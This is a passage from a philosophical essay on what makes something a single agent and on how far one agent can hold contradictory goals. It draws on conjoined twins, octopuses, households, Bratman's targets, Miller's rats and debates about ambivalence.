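Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, share less of their bodies but more of their brains. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay most sensory signals to the rest of the brain. Their family says that each can see some of what the other sees. Susan Dominus reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, and that Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Most of the evidence comes from the family and journalists, so it is unclear exactly how much the twins share.

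If the ketchup story is accurate, the twins experienced the same taste, but Krista enjoyed it and Tatiana was disgusted. In one person these reactions would be ambivalence, but between the twins they were a disagreement, because Krista could count her own pleasure as a reason to keep eating without having to count Tatiana's disgust as a reason for herself to stop. Two agents can apparently share a good deal of information without becoming one agent.

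### Octopus arms and divided genes

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. In 2001, Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain. When they stimulated the arm, it still reached out much as an intact animal's arm does. The brain can still direct an arm, however. In 2011, Gutnick and colleagues showed that octopuses could learn to guide an arm through a transparent maze to food they could see but the arm couldn't detect.

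An octopus has eight flexible arms covered in suckers, yet it doesn't get tangled up in itself. Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that severed arms grasped almost anything except octopus skin, apparently because a chemical in the skin stops the suckers from gripping. Intact octopuses sometimes did grab severed arms, so the brain can override it. The chemical prevents conflict between the arms, just as the sea slug's hormone keeps the slug from eating its own eggs, and nothing in the octopus has to compare what different arms are doing.

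The octopus therefore has many local controllers, but there is little reason to think it has many agents. An arm that catches a crab passes it to the octopus's only mouth. Nothing in these experiments suggests that an arm has goals it would pursue at the octopus's expense. By contrast, Brittany Hensel can want something that would be bad for her conjoined twin, Abby.

What helps one gene in a body spread may hinder another, and in that sense their interests can be opposed. Spurrett uses this to question Sterelny's claim that the parts of an animal have united interests. For example, a pregnant mammal may later have offspring by another father. Genes that a fetus inherits from its father can then gain if the fetus takes more from its mother than would be best for her other offspring. Some genes in mammals are active only when inherited from the father, and others only when inherited from the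 mother. The biologist David Haig has argued that these two groups of genes have opposite effects on a fetus's growth.

Haig also suggested that conflict between genes could help explain why people feel at odds with themselves. Spurrett rejected this inference from genetic conflict to inner conflict in a 2016 paper. One reason for doubt is that genes with opposed effects on appetite might produce a moderate appetite, with no felt struggle. An animal whose genes had identical interests could also still be hungry and thirsty at once. Conflict between an agent's genes is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for conflict between its desires.

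### A household and a choir

What a family buys can depend on which parent receives the money. This would not happen if a household were a single agent with one budget, as economists used to treat it. In the late 1970s, the British government replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly gone to fathers through their pay, with a benefit paid to mothers. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales found in 1997 that families afterwards spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's.

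Members of a household who depend on the same harvest don't always divide their resources as one efficient agent would. In 1996, Christopher Udry compared plots of land that husbands and wives in Burkina Faso farmed separately. The households used much more manure and labour on the men's plots, even when the women were growing the same crop in the same year. He estimated that moving some of those resources to the women's plots would have raised output by about 6 per cent.

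A group can also act as one agent without sharing a body or a budget. Suppose a choir's members live in different towns and pay their own fares. They have been invited to sing abroad and have agreed to go only if the music is ready and enough singers are free. A committee of three has to decide.

| Member | Is the music ready? | Are enough singers free? | Should the choir go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
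| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members are consistent, but the majority accepts that both conditions are met and still votes against going. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss problems of this kind in *Group Agency* (2011). The committee could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the two conditions and accepting whatever follows. The choir would then go, although two of the three members thought it shouldn't.

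If the committee follows that procedure and the singers turn up, the choir has made a decision and carried it out. It is reasonable to call the choir an agent, at least when it comes to concerts, and Rovane's account of agency would allow it. The choir does face scarcity, as people do in almost anything they do together, since it can perform only one piece at a time. But the singers have this problem because they decided to sing together, so it can't be the reason they did.

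### What rivals lack

These cases support an argument against the idea that scarcity makes one agent.

1. Goals that need the same scarce resource compete for it.
2. If the competitors are to make good use of the resource, something has to settle which of them gets it.
3. Separate agents also compete for scarce resources, and they can settle the matter by force, by taking turns or by trading.
4. So neither the competition nor its settlement makes the competitors parts of one agent.

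The Hensel twins are two agents even though they can't leave each other, so whatever makes several competitors one agent must be something the twins lack. This answers a possible objection to the third step, that rivals can usually leave each other whereas a person's drives can't.

A shared fate can lead things to cooperate without making them one agent. The genes in a body mostly cooperate because they usually depend on the same animal surviving and reproducing. Conjoined twins who share a bloodstream also depend on each other to survive, which gives them an excellent reason to cooperate, but they can do so as two separate agents.

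Sharing information is a better candidate for what makes parts into one agent than sharing a body or a budget. The patient with a centimetre of intact fibres can do things that patients with complete cuts cannot, and the choir can't act on its decision unless someone tells the singers. Some exchange of information seems necessary for any agent with parts. It isn't sufficient, since the Hogan twins seem to share sensations but are still two agents, and a married couple may know each other's aims perfectly and work against them.

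The choir's case suggests that the missing element is a procedure that everyone accepts. This explains how a decision can belong to the whole group even if most members would have chosen differently. But two countries that share a river can also accept a procedure, such as a treaty that lets each take water on alternate days. They remain two agents because each treats the treaty only as a limit on how it pursues its own aims. If Ben starts practising for the concert he voted against and helps find more singers, he is instead planning from the choir's decision as if it were his own.

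Many arrangements fall between these two. The Hensels might plan a lesson together, as the choir plans a concert, but take turns choosing what to wear, as the countries take turns with the river. They could then be one agent when planning lessons and two when choosing clothes.

This criterion applies only to beings that can accept a procedure, which hunger and thirst cannot. An animal's unity must have a simpler basis. Its parts exchange information, they all depend on the animal's survival, and none has a separate life to pursue at the others' expense. That seems enough to make an octopus one agent in the modest sense in which animals are agents. Two thinkers who share a body would need more than this to be one agent, because each can ask what she herself has reason to do.

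### Korsgaard's best reply

Korsgaard can accept most of this, because she doesn't think sharing a body automatically makes one agent. She writes that the two hemispheres of the brain are no more deeply related than two married people, who "share the same quarters and, with luck, they communicate". She also says that two people who communicate can become a single agent for a given activity. So she can say that the Hensels are one agent when they drive and two when one of them marries. She can also say that the woman whose hands fought over her fingers needed to be unified but wasn't at that moment.

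On this reading, sharing a body creates an urgent need to become one agent, and an accepted way of deciding meets that need. Her comparison of a person with a state fits this reading, since citizens might never have written a constitution if they had not lived on the same land.

Korsgaard also notes that sharing a body can help the hemispheres coordinate, as well as making it necessary. She says that if the left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right hemisphere feels the tug and looks too. Cross-cueing would work similarly. The hemispheres can therefore pass information through the body as well as compete over it, and this may explain more about how split-brain patients manage their daily lives than the need to share limbs does.

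The Hensels remain a problem for Korsgaard's claim that each person is one agent because she has one life to lead. In a footnote, Korsgaard says that several simultaneous copies of a person would not be one person, since they would not necessarily lead a common life. The Hensels lead a common life in most outward respects, living in the same house and teaching the same class, but they are still two people. Korsgaard could answer that a common life requires common reasons, and that Abby's reasons for marrying were not reasons for Brittany to marry. That is a good answer, but it means that sharing reasons is what unifies an agent, and people can share reasons without sharing a body.

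## How far can an agent hold contradictory goals at once?

If one person had both Krista Hogan's liking for ketchup and her twin's disgust at it, and wanted both to keep eating and to stop, her goals would be contradictory. Whether she could hold both depends on what kind of goals they are. People can want incompatible things for years and can sometimes sensibly pursue them, but intending both is harder to defend, and nobody can carry out both.

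### Wanting a thing and wanting its opposite

In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett describe someone deciding whether to have a child. She wants to look after somebody from the beginning of their life, but she also wants not to have a child, because she likes sleeping through the night and worries about carbon emissions. She has thought about it carefully and still can't say which would be better. She seems to want p and to want not-p.

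Some philosophers would say that she really wants one aspect of having a child and one aspect of not having one. Frank Jackson worked out a theory of this kind in 1985. In his example, a teacher would like wine with dinner but decides against it because he has logic exercises to mark afterwards. He ranks marking the exercises first, drinking wine and not marking second, and doing neither last. His desire to mark is his preference for the first over the second, and his desire for wine is his preference for the second over the third. Both preferences fit in one consistent ranking, so his desires don't contradict each other.

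Feldman and Hazlett accept that some cases are like this but deny that all are. Jackson's teacher has made up his mind, while the woman thinking about a child ranks neither option above the other. Jackson's method can't reveal a hidden ranking if she doesn't have one.

A defender of the aspect theory could give up the ranking and still say that someone torn over having a child wants companionship and sleep, which don't contradict each other. But this may confuse what she wants with her reason for wanting it. Williams's thirsty man, who wanted to stay in his chair, would have been content with any drink within reach. Someone who wants a child for the companionship usually wouldn't be content with a dog, because she wants a child and companionship is only part of the reason.

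The philosopher Patricia Marino argues instead, in *On essentially conflicting desires*, that desires are inconsistent when they cannot all be fulfilled, whatever their logical form. If I want to be taller than my brother and also want him to be taller than me, neither desire is the negation of the other, but it is impossible to satisfy both. Splitting a desire into aspects therefore helps only if the aspects could occur together. A man choosing between two lives might want a child to depend on him and also want nobody to depend on him, and these desires conflict even though they are already about aspects of those lives.

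Marino also argues that essential conflicts are common and no worse for an agent than contingent ones. This seems right about frustration, since the agent goes without something either way. But a contingent conflict can leave the agent some hope of satisfying both desires. The woman with the free evening could ask for a later deadline, whereas nobody can both have a child and not have one. That makes some essential conflicts harder to bear, though many contingent conflicts are just as hopeless in practice.

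Even if people do have contradictory desires, there is still the question of whether they should. Greenspan argued in 1980 that two opposed emotions can both be appropriate because each needs to answer only to some of the relevant reasons. Feldman and Hazlett object that this makes it sound as if the undecided woman forgets half of the reasons whenever she feels one of her desires, when she has all of them in view. They argue that belief and desire respond to different things. A proposition can't be both true and false, but having a child can be good in some ways and bad in others. If it is fitting to want whatever is good in some way, it can be fitting to want a child and fitting to want not to have one. But having a child and not having one can't each be the *best* thing to do.

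### Do opposed desires cancel out?

The motivational view, on which a desire is just a disposition to act, has trouble explaining contradictory desires. If a person is equally disposed to bring about p and to prevent it, the two dispositions seem to cancel out, which would make her no different from someone who didn't care about p.

In *Desires and Dispositions*, Ashwell (2009) argues that a single object can have conflicting dispositions without their cancelling each other. On her view, a person has such dispositions when she wants coffee for the taste but also wants to refrain so that she can sleep. In *Conflicts of desire*, Ashwell argues against the assumption that a person's mental states fix her dispositions only as a whole, which would mean that conflicting states can't produce conflicting dispositions.

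Two people pushing equally hard on opposite sides of a door illustrate her point. The door stays still, as it would if nobody were pushing, but it will fly open if one of them slips. Similarly, the coffee drinker will reach for the cup as soon as she hears that the coffee is decaffeinated, without needing to acquire a new desire first. Someone who had never wanted coffee would not reach for it on hearing the same news.

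The worry also depends on treating action as the only sign of desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who wants tea also finds the lack of it unpleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that it seems like a good idea. A person with two opposed desires may have both sets of signs while doing nothing. *Whimsical Desires* (2007) goes further and argues that a desire need not involve any disposition to act, since people have desires that no action could help to realise. A man who would love to have heard Mozart play can do nothing about it. If he is also glad not to have lived in the eighteenth century, he has no tendencies to act that could cancel out.

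### Aiming at two targets

Intentions allow less conflict. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, tests them with a series of imagined video games. In the first, a skilled player guides a missile toward a target and hits it, though the game is difficult and she doubted she would succeed. Bratman thinks she hits it intentionally, since she was trying to and her success wasn't just luck. He then adds a second game with its own target, and the player, who is ambidextrous, plays both at once, one with each hand.

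In the last version, the two games are linked. The player gets a reward for hitting either target, but she knows she can't hit both, because the machines shut down if both are about to be hit. She decides to play both anyway. If each shot would succeed 30 per cent of the time on its own, playing one game gives her a 30 per cent chance of the reward, and playing both gives her 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. Playing both improves her chance only when each shot is more likely to miss than to hit. If each shot would succeed 60 per cent of the time, playing both would lower her chance to 48 per cent, and she should concentrate on one.

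Bratman uses this case to argue against what he calls the Simple View, that a person does something intentionally only if they intend to do it. Suppose she hits target 1.

1. She hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she intended to hit target 1.
3. She treated the two targets exactly alike, so she must have intended to hit target 2 as well.
4. She knew that she couldn't hit both, and it is irrational to hold intentions that one knows one can't carry out together.
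5. But she was not irrational.

So the Simple View is false. The player tried to hit each target but did not intend to hit either. She may have intended something weaker, such as to try to hit each one.

One way to save the Simple View is to say that Bratman's player intentionally hit one of the two targets, but did not intentionally hit target 1 in particular. Bratman thinks this would be true of someone who fired a single gun in the general direction of both. But his player watches each target separately, corrects each missile by what she sees, and stops because she sees that she has hit target 1. It would be odd to say that she did all this without hitting target 1 intentionally.

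Other philosophers keep the link between trying and intending and give up the fourth step instead. They think the player reasonably intends to hit both targets. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, offers them a weaker rule: a person who intends one thing should not intend another if she believes that *intending* the second would prevent the first. The player can satisfy this rule because she has little confidence that intending to hit target 2 will result in her hitting it. If target 2 were so easy that she was sure to hit it once she intended to, intending to hit it would prevent her from hitting target 1.

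Núñez claims only that people persuaded by such cases could accept his rule, not that it is the right one. Both his rule and Bratman's forbid the woman with the free evening to intend both the hospital visit and the application, because she is confident that if she intends to go to the hospital, she will get there and miss her deadline.

Whichever rule is correct, an agent can have good reason to direct her behaviour at two incompatible outcomes at the same time, and in that sense she has incompatible goals. But the player is hedging, which requires that she doubt she will succeed and that she gain something whichever target she hits. Neither target matters to her for its own sake. It would be stranger to pursue both hitting target 1 and *not* hitting target 1. The nearest ordinary case may be a person playing chess against herself, who looks for White's best move and then for Black's best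 reply. However, she pursues these aims in turn, and the only result she intends is a good game.

### Held at a distance

When conflicting goals require opposite movements, an agent may end up making neither. In the 1940s the psychologist Neal Miller studied hungry rats that had learned to run down an alley to food and had then received electric shocks when they reached it. When put back at the start, they typically ran part of the way and stopped.

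Miller explained this with two gradients. The rat's tendency to approach the food and its tendency to avoid the place where it received the shock both grow as it gets closer, but avoidance grows faster. For example, at distance x from the food, approach might have a strength of 10 − x and avoidance a strength of 16 − 3x.

| Distance from the food | Approach | Avoidance | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
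| 5 | 5 | 1 | Toward the food |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | Toward the food |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | None |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | Away from the food |
| 1 | 9 | 13 | Away from the food |

The two are equal where 10 − x = 16 − 3x, which gives x = 3. The rat stops there and comes back if something moves it a little either way, because each step forward increases its reason to retreat. But if an ass between two bales of hay leans toward one, the pull of that bale increases and the pull of the other falls, so any small movement ends the conflict.

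In this model, reducing the rat's fear at every distance can leave it more afraid than before, because it moves closer to the food. If avoidance falls by 4 at every distance, to 12 − 3x, the balance point moves to x = 1, where both tendencies have a strength of 9. The rat would reach the food only if avoidance fell by more than 6.

Judson Brown measured the gradients in 1948 by putting rats in a harness and recording how hard they pulled. Rats running to food pulled fairly hard even from far away, while rats running from a place where they had been shocked pulled very hard near it and hardly at all at a distance. But the avoidance gradient isn't always steeper. Eliot Hearst found the reverse in monkeys in 1960, in an experiment that varied the brightness of a light rather than distance. Miller's explanation therefore depends on the slopes of the gradients, which an experimenter has to check.

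Two tendencies oppose each other in the rat at x = 3, like the people at the door, but the rat stands still, which isn't a contradictory action. People can often leave such a position without settling the conflict that put them there. Feldman and Hazlett describe someone who can't decide whether to eat a delicious but unhealthy éclair and finally flips a coin. She ends up eating it, but she has formed no view about which choice is better, so she is as ambivalent while eating as she was before.

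### Mixed feelings

Psychologists have tested whether people have opposed feelings at the same moment. Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and John Cacioppo (2001) questioned people at a cinema showing *Life Is Beautiful*, a film about a father who jokes with his son to protect him from the horror of a concentration camp. About 10 per cent of those asked before the film said they felt both happy and sad, compared with 44 per cent of those asked afterwards. Students were also more likely to report both feelings on graduation day than on an ordinary day.

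Someone who ticks both boxes might be switching between happiness and sadness. To test this, Larsen and McGraw (2011) had people watch part of the film and hold down one button whenever they felt happy and another whenever they felt sad. Many sometimes held down both at once. That makes slow alternation unlikely, though a person could hold both buttons while switching too quickly to report. In 2015 Raul Berrios and colleagues combined the results of several dozen studies and concluded that mixed emotions are a real experience and not a product of how researchers measure them.

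These results are weaker evidence for contradictory desires, and Jackson could accept all of them. A graduate who is happy to have finished and sad to be leaving her friends has feelings about two different things, and she need not want to stay.

Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues (2009) studied something closer to a conflict over what to do. They measured sweating, a sign of arousal, in people thinking about an issue on which they could see both sides. Ambivalent people became more aroused than others when they had to commit themselves to one side, but not when they could leave the matter open. So the discomfort seems to come more from having to choose between opposed attitudes than from having them.

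### Goal conflict and well-being

Robert Emmons and Laura King (1988) asked students to list what they were typically trying to do, such as make new friends or get good grades, and to rate how much each aim interfered with the others. They measured ambivalence separately by asking how unhappy the students would be if they succeeded. Students with more conflict and more ambivalence reported more negative emotion and more physical complaints. They also spent more time thinking about their conflicting aims and less time acting on them, which is roughly what Miller's model predicts.

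Later studies sometimes disagreed. Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal (2017) combined them in a meta-analysis and found that people whose goals conflict more tend to have lower well-being and more distress. The correlations were modest, so many people with conflicting goals are doing well.

A correlation between goal conflict and unhappiness also doesn't show which causes the other. Conflict may make people unhappy, but unhappy people may find everything harder to fit together and so rate their goals as more conflicting. A third factor could cause both. A single parent with two jobs has many conflicting goals and little sleep, and the lack of sleep may cause most of the unhappiness. Following people over time helps only partly, because their circumstances change along with their goals.

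Most of these studies also measure contingent conflict. A student who says that her part-time job interferes with her degree is short of time, and a larger grant might solve the problem. A correlation between such conflicts and distress is weak evidence about someone who both wants a child and wants not to have one. Emmons and King's question about success comes closer to measuring that kind of conflict, but someone with no doubt about a goal might still expect to be unhappy about achieving it because of the side effects.

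Mixed feelings may even accompany some kinds of well-being. Berrios and colleagues reported in 2018 that people with more mixed emotions tended to find more meaning and purpose in what they were doing. Meaningful goals are often difficult, so here too the mixed emotions and the sense of meaning could have a common cause.

### Does ambivalence defeat the will?

Frankfurt reserves the word "ambivalence" for conflicts in which the person has disowned neither side and the opposition isn't just a matter of circumstances. A smoker who has rejected her craving is therefore not ambivalent, but a woman undecided about having a child is. He thinks ambivalence is self-defeating, much like believing a contradiction, because whatever the person does for one side she undoes for the other. In his 2005 lectures, Frankfurt traces the problem to people's ability to stand back from themselves, which lets them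 supervise their own desires but also spoils their spontaneity and leaves them uncertain who they are.

The philosopher D. Justin Coates rejects the case against ambivalence in *In Praise of Ambivalence*. Opponents of ambivalence say that an ambivalent person can't resolve her will in the way autonomy requires, can't fully affirm the life she chooses, and acts in self-defeating ways.

The objection that contradictory goals are self-defeating is the easiest to test against cases. It applies to someone who accepts a job and then keeps missing the train to work, but not to the person who flips a coin over whether to eat the éclair and then eats it. In *On How Practical Identities Form a Successful Guide for Practical Deliberation*, van Gils (2019) argues that people with divided commitments need not be paralysed. His example is a woman who believes as a Christian that she must not kill and as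 a revolutionary that violence is sometimes necessary. He suggests that she can explore ways of acting that express both commitments, without ranking one above the other. She might organise strikes, for instance, but that wouldn't help her if she had to decide whether to fire a gun.

van Gils also points out that the ideal of unity gives little guidance. Juliet could become unified by putting Romeo before her family or by putting her family before Romeo, so the ideal can't tell her which to choose. Frankfurt himself conceded that some people can't overcome their divisions, and advised them to hang on to their sense of humour.

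An ambivalent person can resist whichever desire is stronger at the moment. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, notes that people seem to use self-control while still ambivalent, although the standard account says self-control means acting on the option one ranks higher. A man who is undecided about leaving his job can still make himself finish the week's work. Koi concludes that self-control doesn't depend on such a ranking.

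Frankfurt's opponents have more trouble with affirmation. A mother who remains ambivalent about having had a child can't embrace her life without reservation, and she may feel this as a loss. Marino replies, in a 2011 paper that extends her argument from desires to values, that valuing things that can't exist together is neither irrational nor self-undermining. Coates goes further and thinks that being wholehearted can be a fault. If the mother had strong reasons to want the life she gave up, having no reservations would mean that she no longer saw them. This argument is persuasive when there are good reasons on both sides, but it doesn't support ambivalence about, say, whether to return a borrowed car.

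Part of the dispute may depend on what Frankfurt means. *Ambivalence* (2010) charges him with a serious ambiguity between willing something and identifying with it. The mother may have fully decided what to do, and done it, without siding completely with the desire that moved her. Ambivalence does get in the way of action if it is a failure to decide, but it need not if it is only a failure to side completely with one desire.

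Hili Razinsky, who has written a book on ambivalence, denies that it divides a person. On her account, the two attitudes are opposed from the point of view of the person who has them, and each is partly what it is because of the other. A father who wants his daughter to leave home and also wants her to stay may help her pack and keep finding things she has forgotten. We couldn't properly understand either desire if we treated it as belonging to a separate part of him. If so, ambivalence requires a good deal of unity, since two strangers with opposite wishes about the daughter would not be ambivalent. Lewis's beliefs about the streets of Princeton, by contrast, could remain inconsistent only while he kept them apart.

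### When there is nothing left to interpret

There may still be a limit to how far an agent's goals can contradict each other. Davidson argued that a mind can be only partly irrational, and he extended this argument from beliefs to preferences by comparing preference with length. If one stick seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would doubt that we were measuring length. An occasional cycle like this could be a mistake, but if every comparison produced one, the word "longer" would have no use. Similarly, Davidson thought that if all of a person's choices formed such cycles, we could not attribute any preferences to them.

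The American philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. In his view, having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways we can predict by assuming that the agent is rational and working out what it ought to believe, want and do. The agent only has to be roughly rational. Dennett imagines a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a cup who takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. The boy plainly wants to sell lemonade and give the right change, but there may be no precise answer to what he believed when he got the sum wrong.

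It is easier to tell that an agent has contradictory goals when the rest of its behavior makes sense. Schelling's smoker, who ground up his cigarettes and then went looking for more, clearly wants both to smoke and to stop, because he knows what cigarettes are and where to buy them, and he chose a good way to destroy the ones he had. If he had ground up his shoes and then looked for cigarettes in a pond, it would be much less clear that he wanted to smoke or to stop.

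One could object that this limits only what observers can find out. A person's desires might be brain states that exist even if they are too disordered for anyone to detect. Davidson and Dennett would ask what makes one of those states a desire to smoke rather than a desire to swim. The obvious answer is that it tends to lead to smoking when she believes cigarettes are available, and that tendency is a pattern. This is a strong reason to deny that a mind with no pattern could have desires, but neither philosopher says how much pattern is enough, and there may be no exact amount.

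Miller's rat is well inside the limit. The experimenter can tell that it wants both to reach the food and to avoid the shock, because it runs toward the food when placed further away than x = 3 and retreats when placed closer. Someone who saw it only at x = 3, where it stands still, could not tell what it wanted. If it ran forward or back at random from every distance, however hungry or frightened it was, the experimenter would have no reason to attribute either goal to it.
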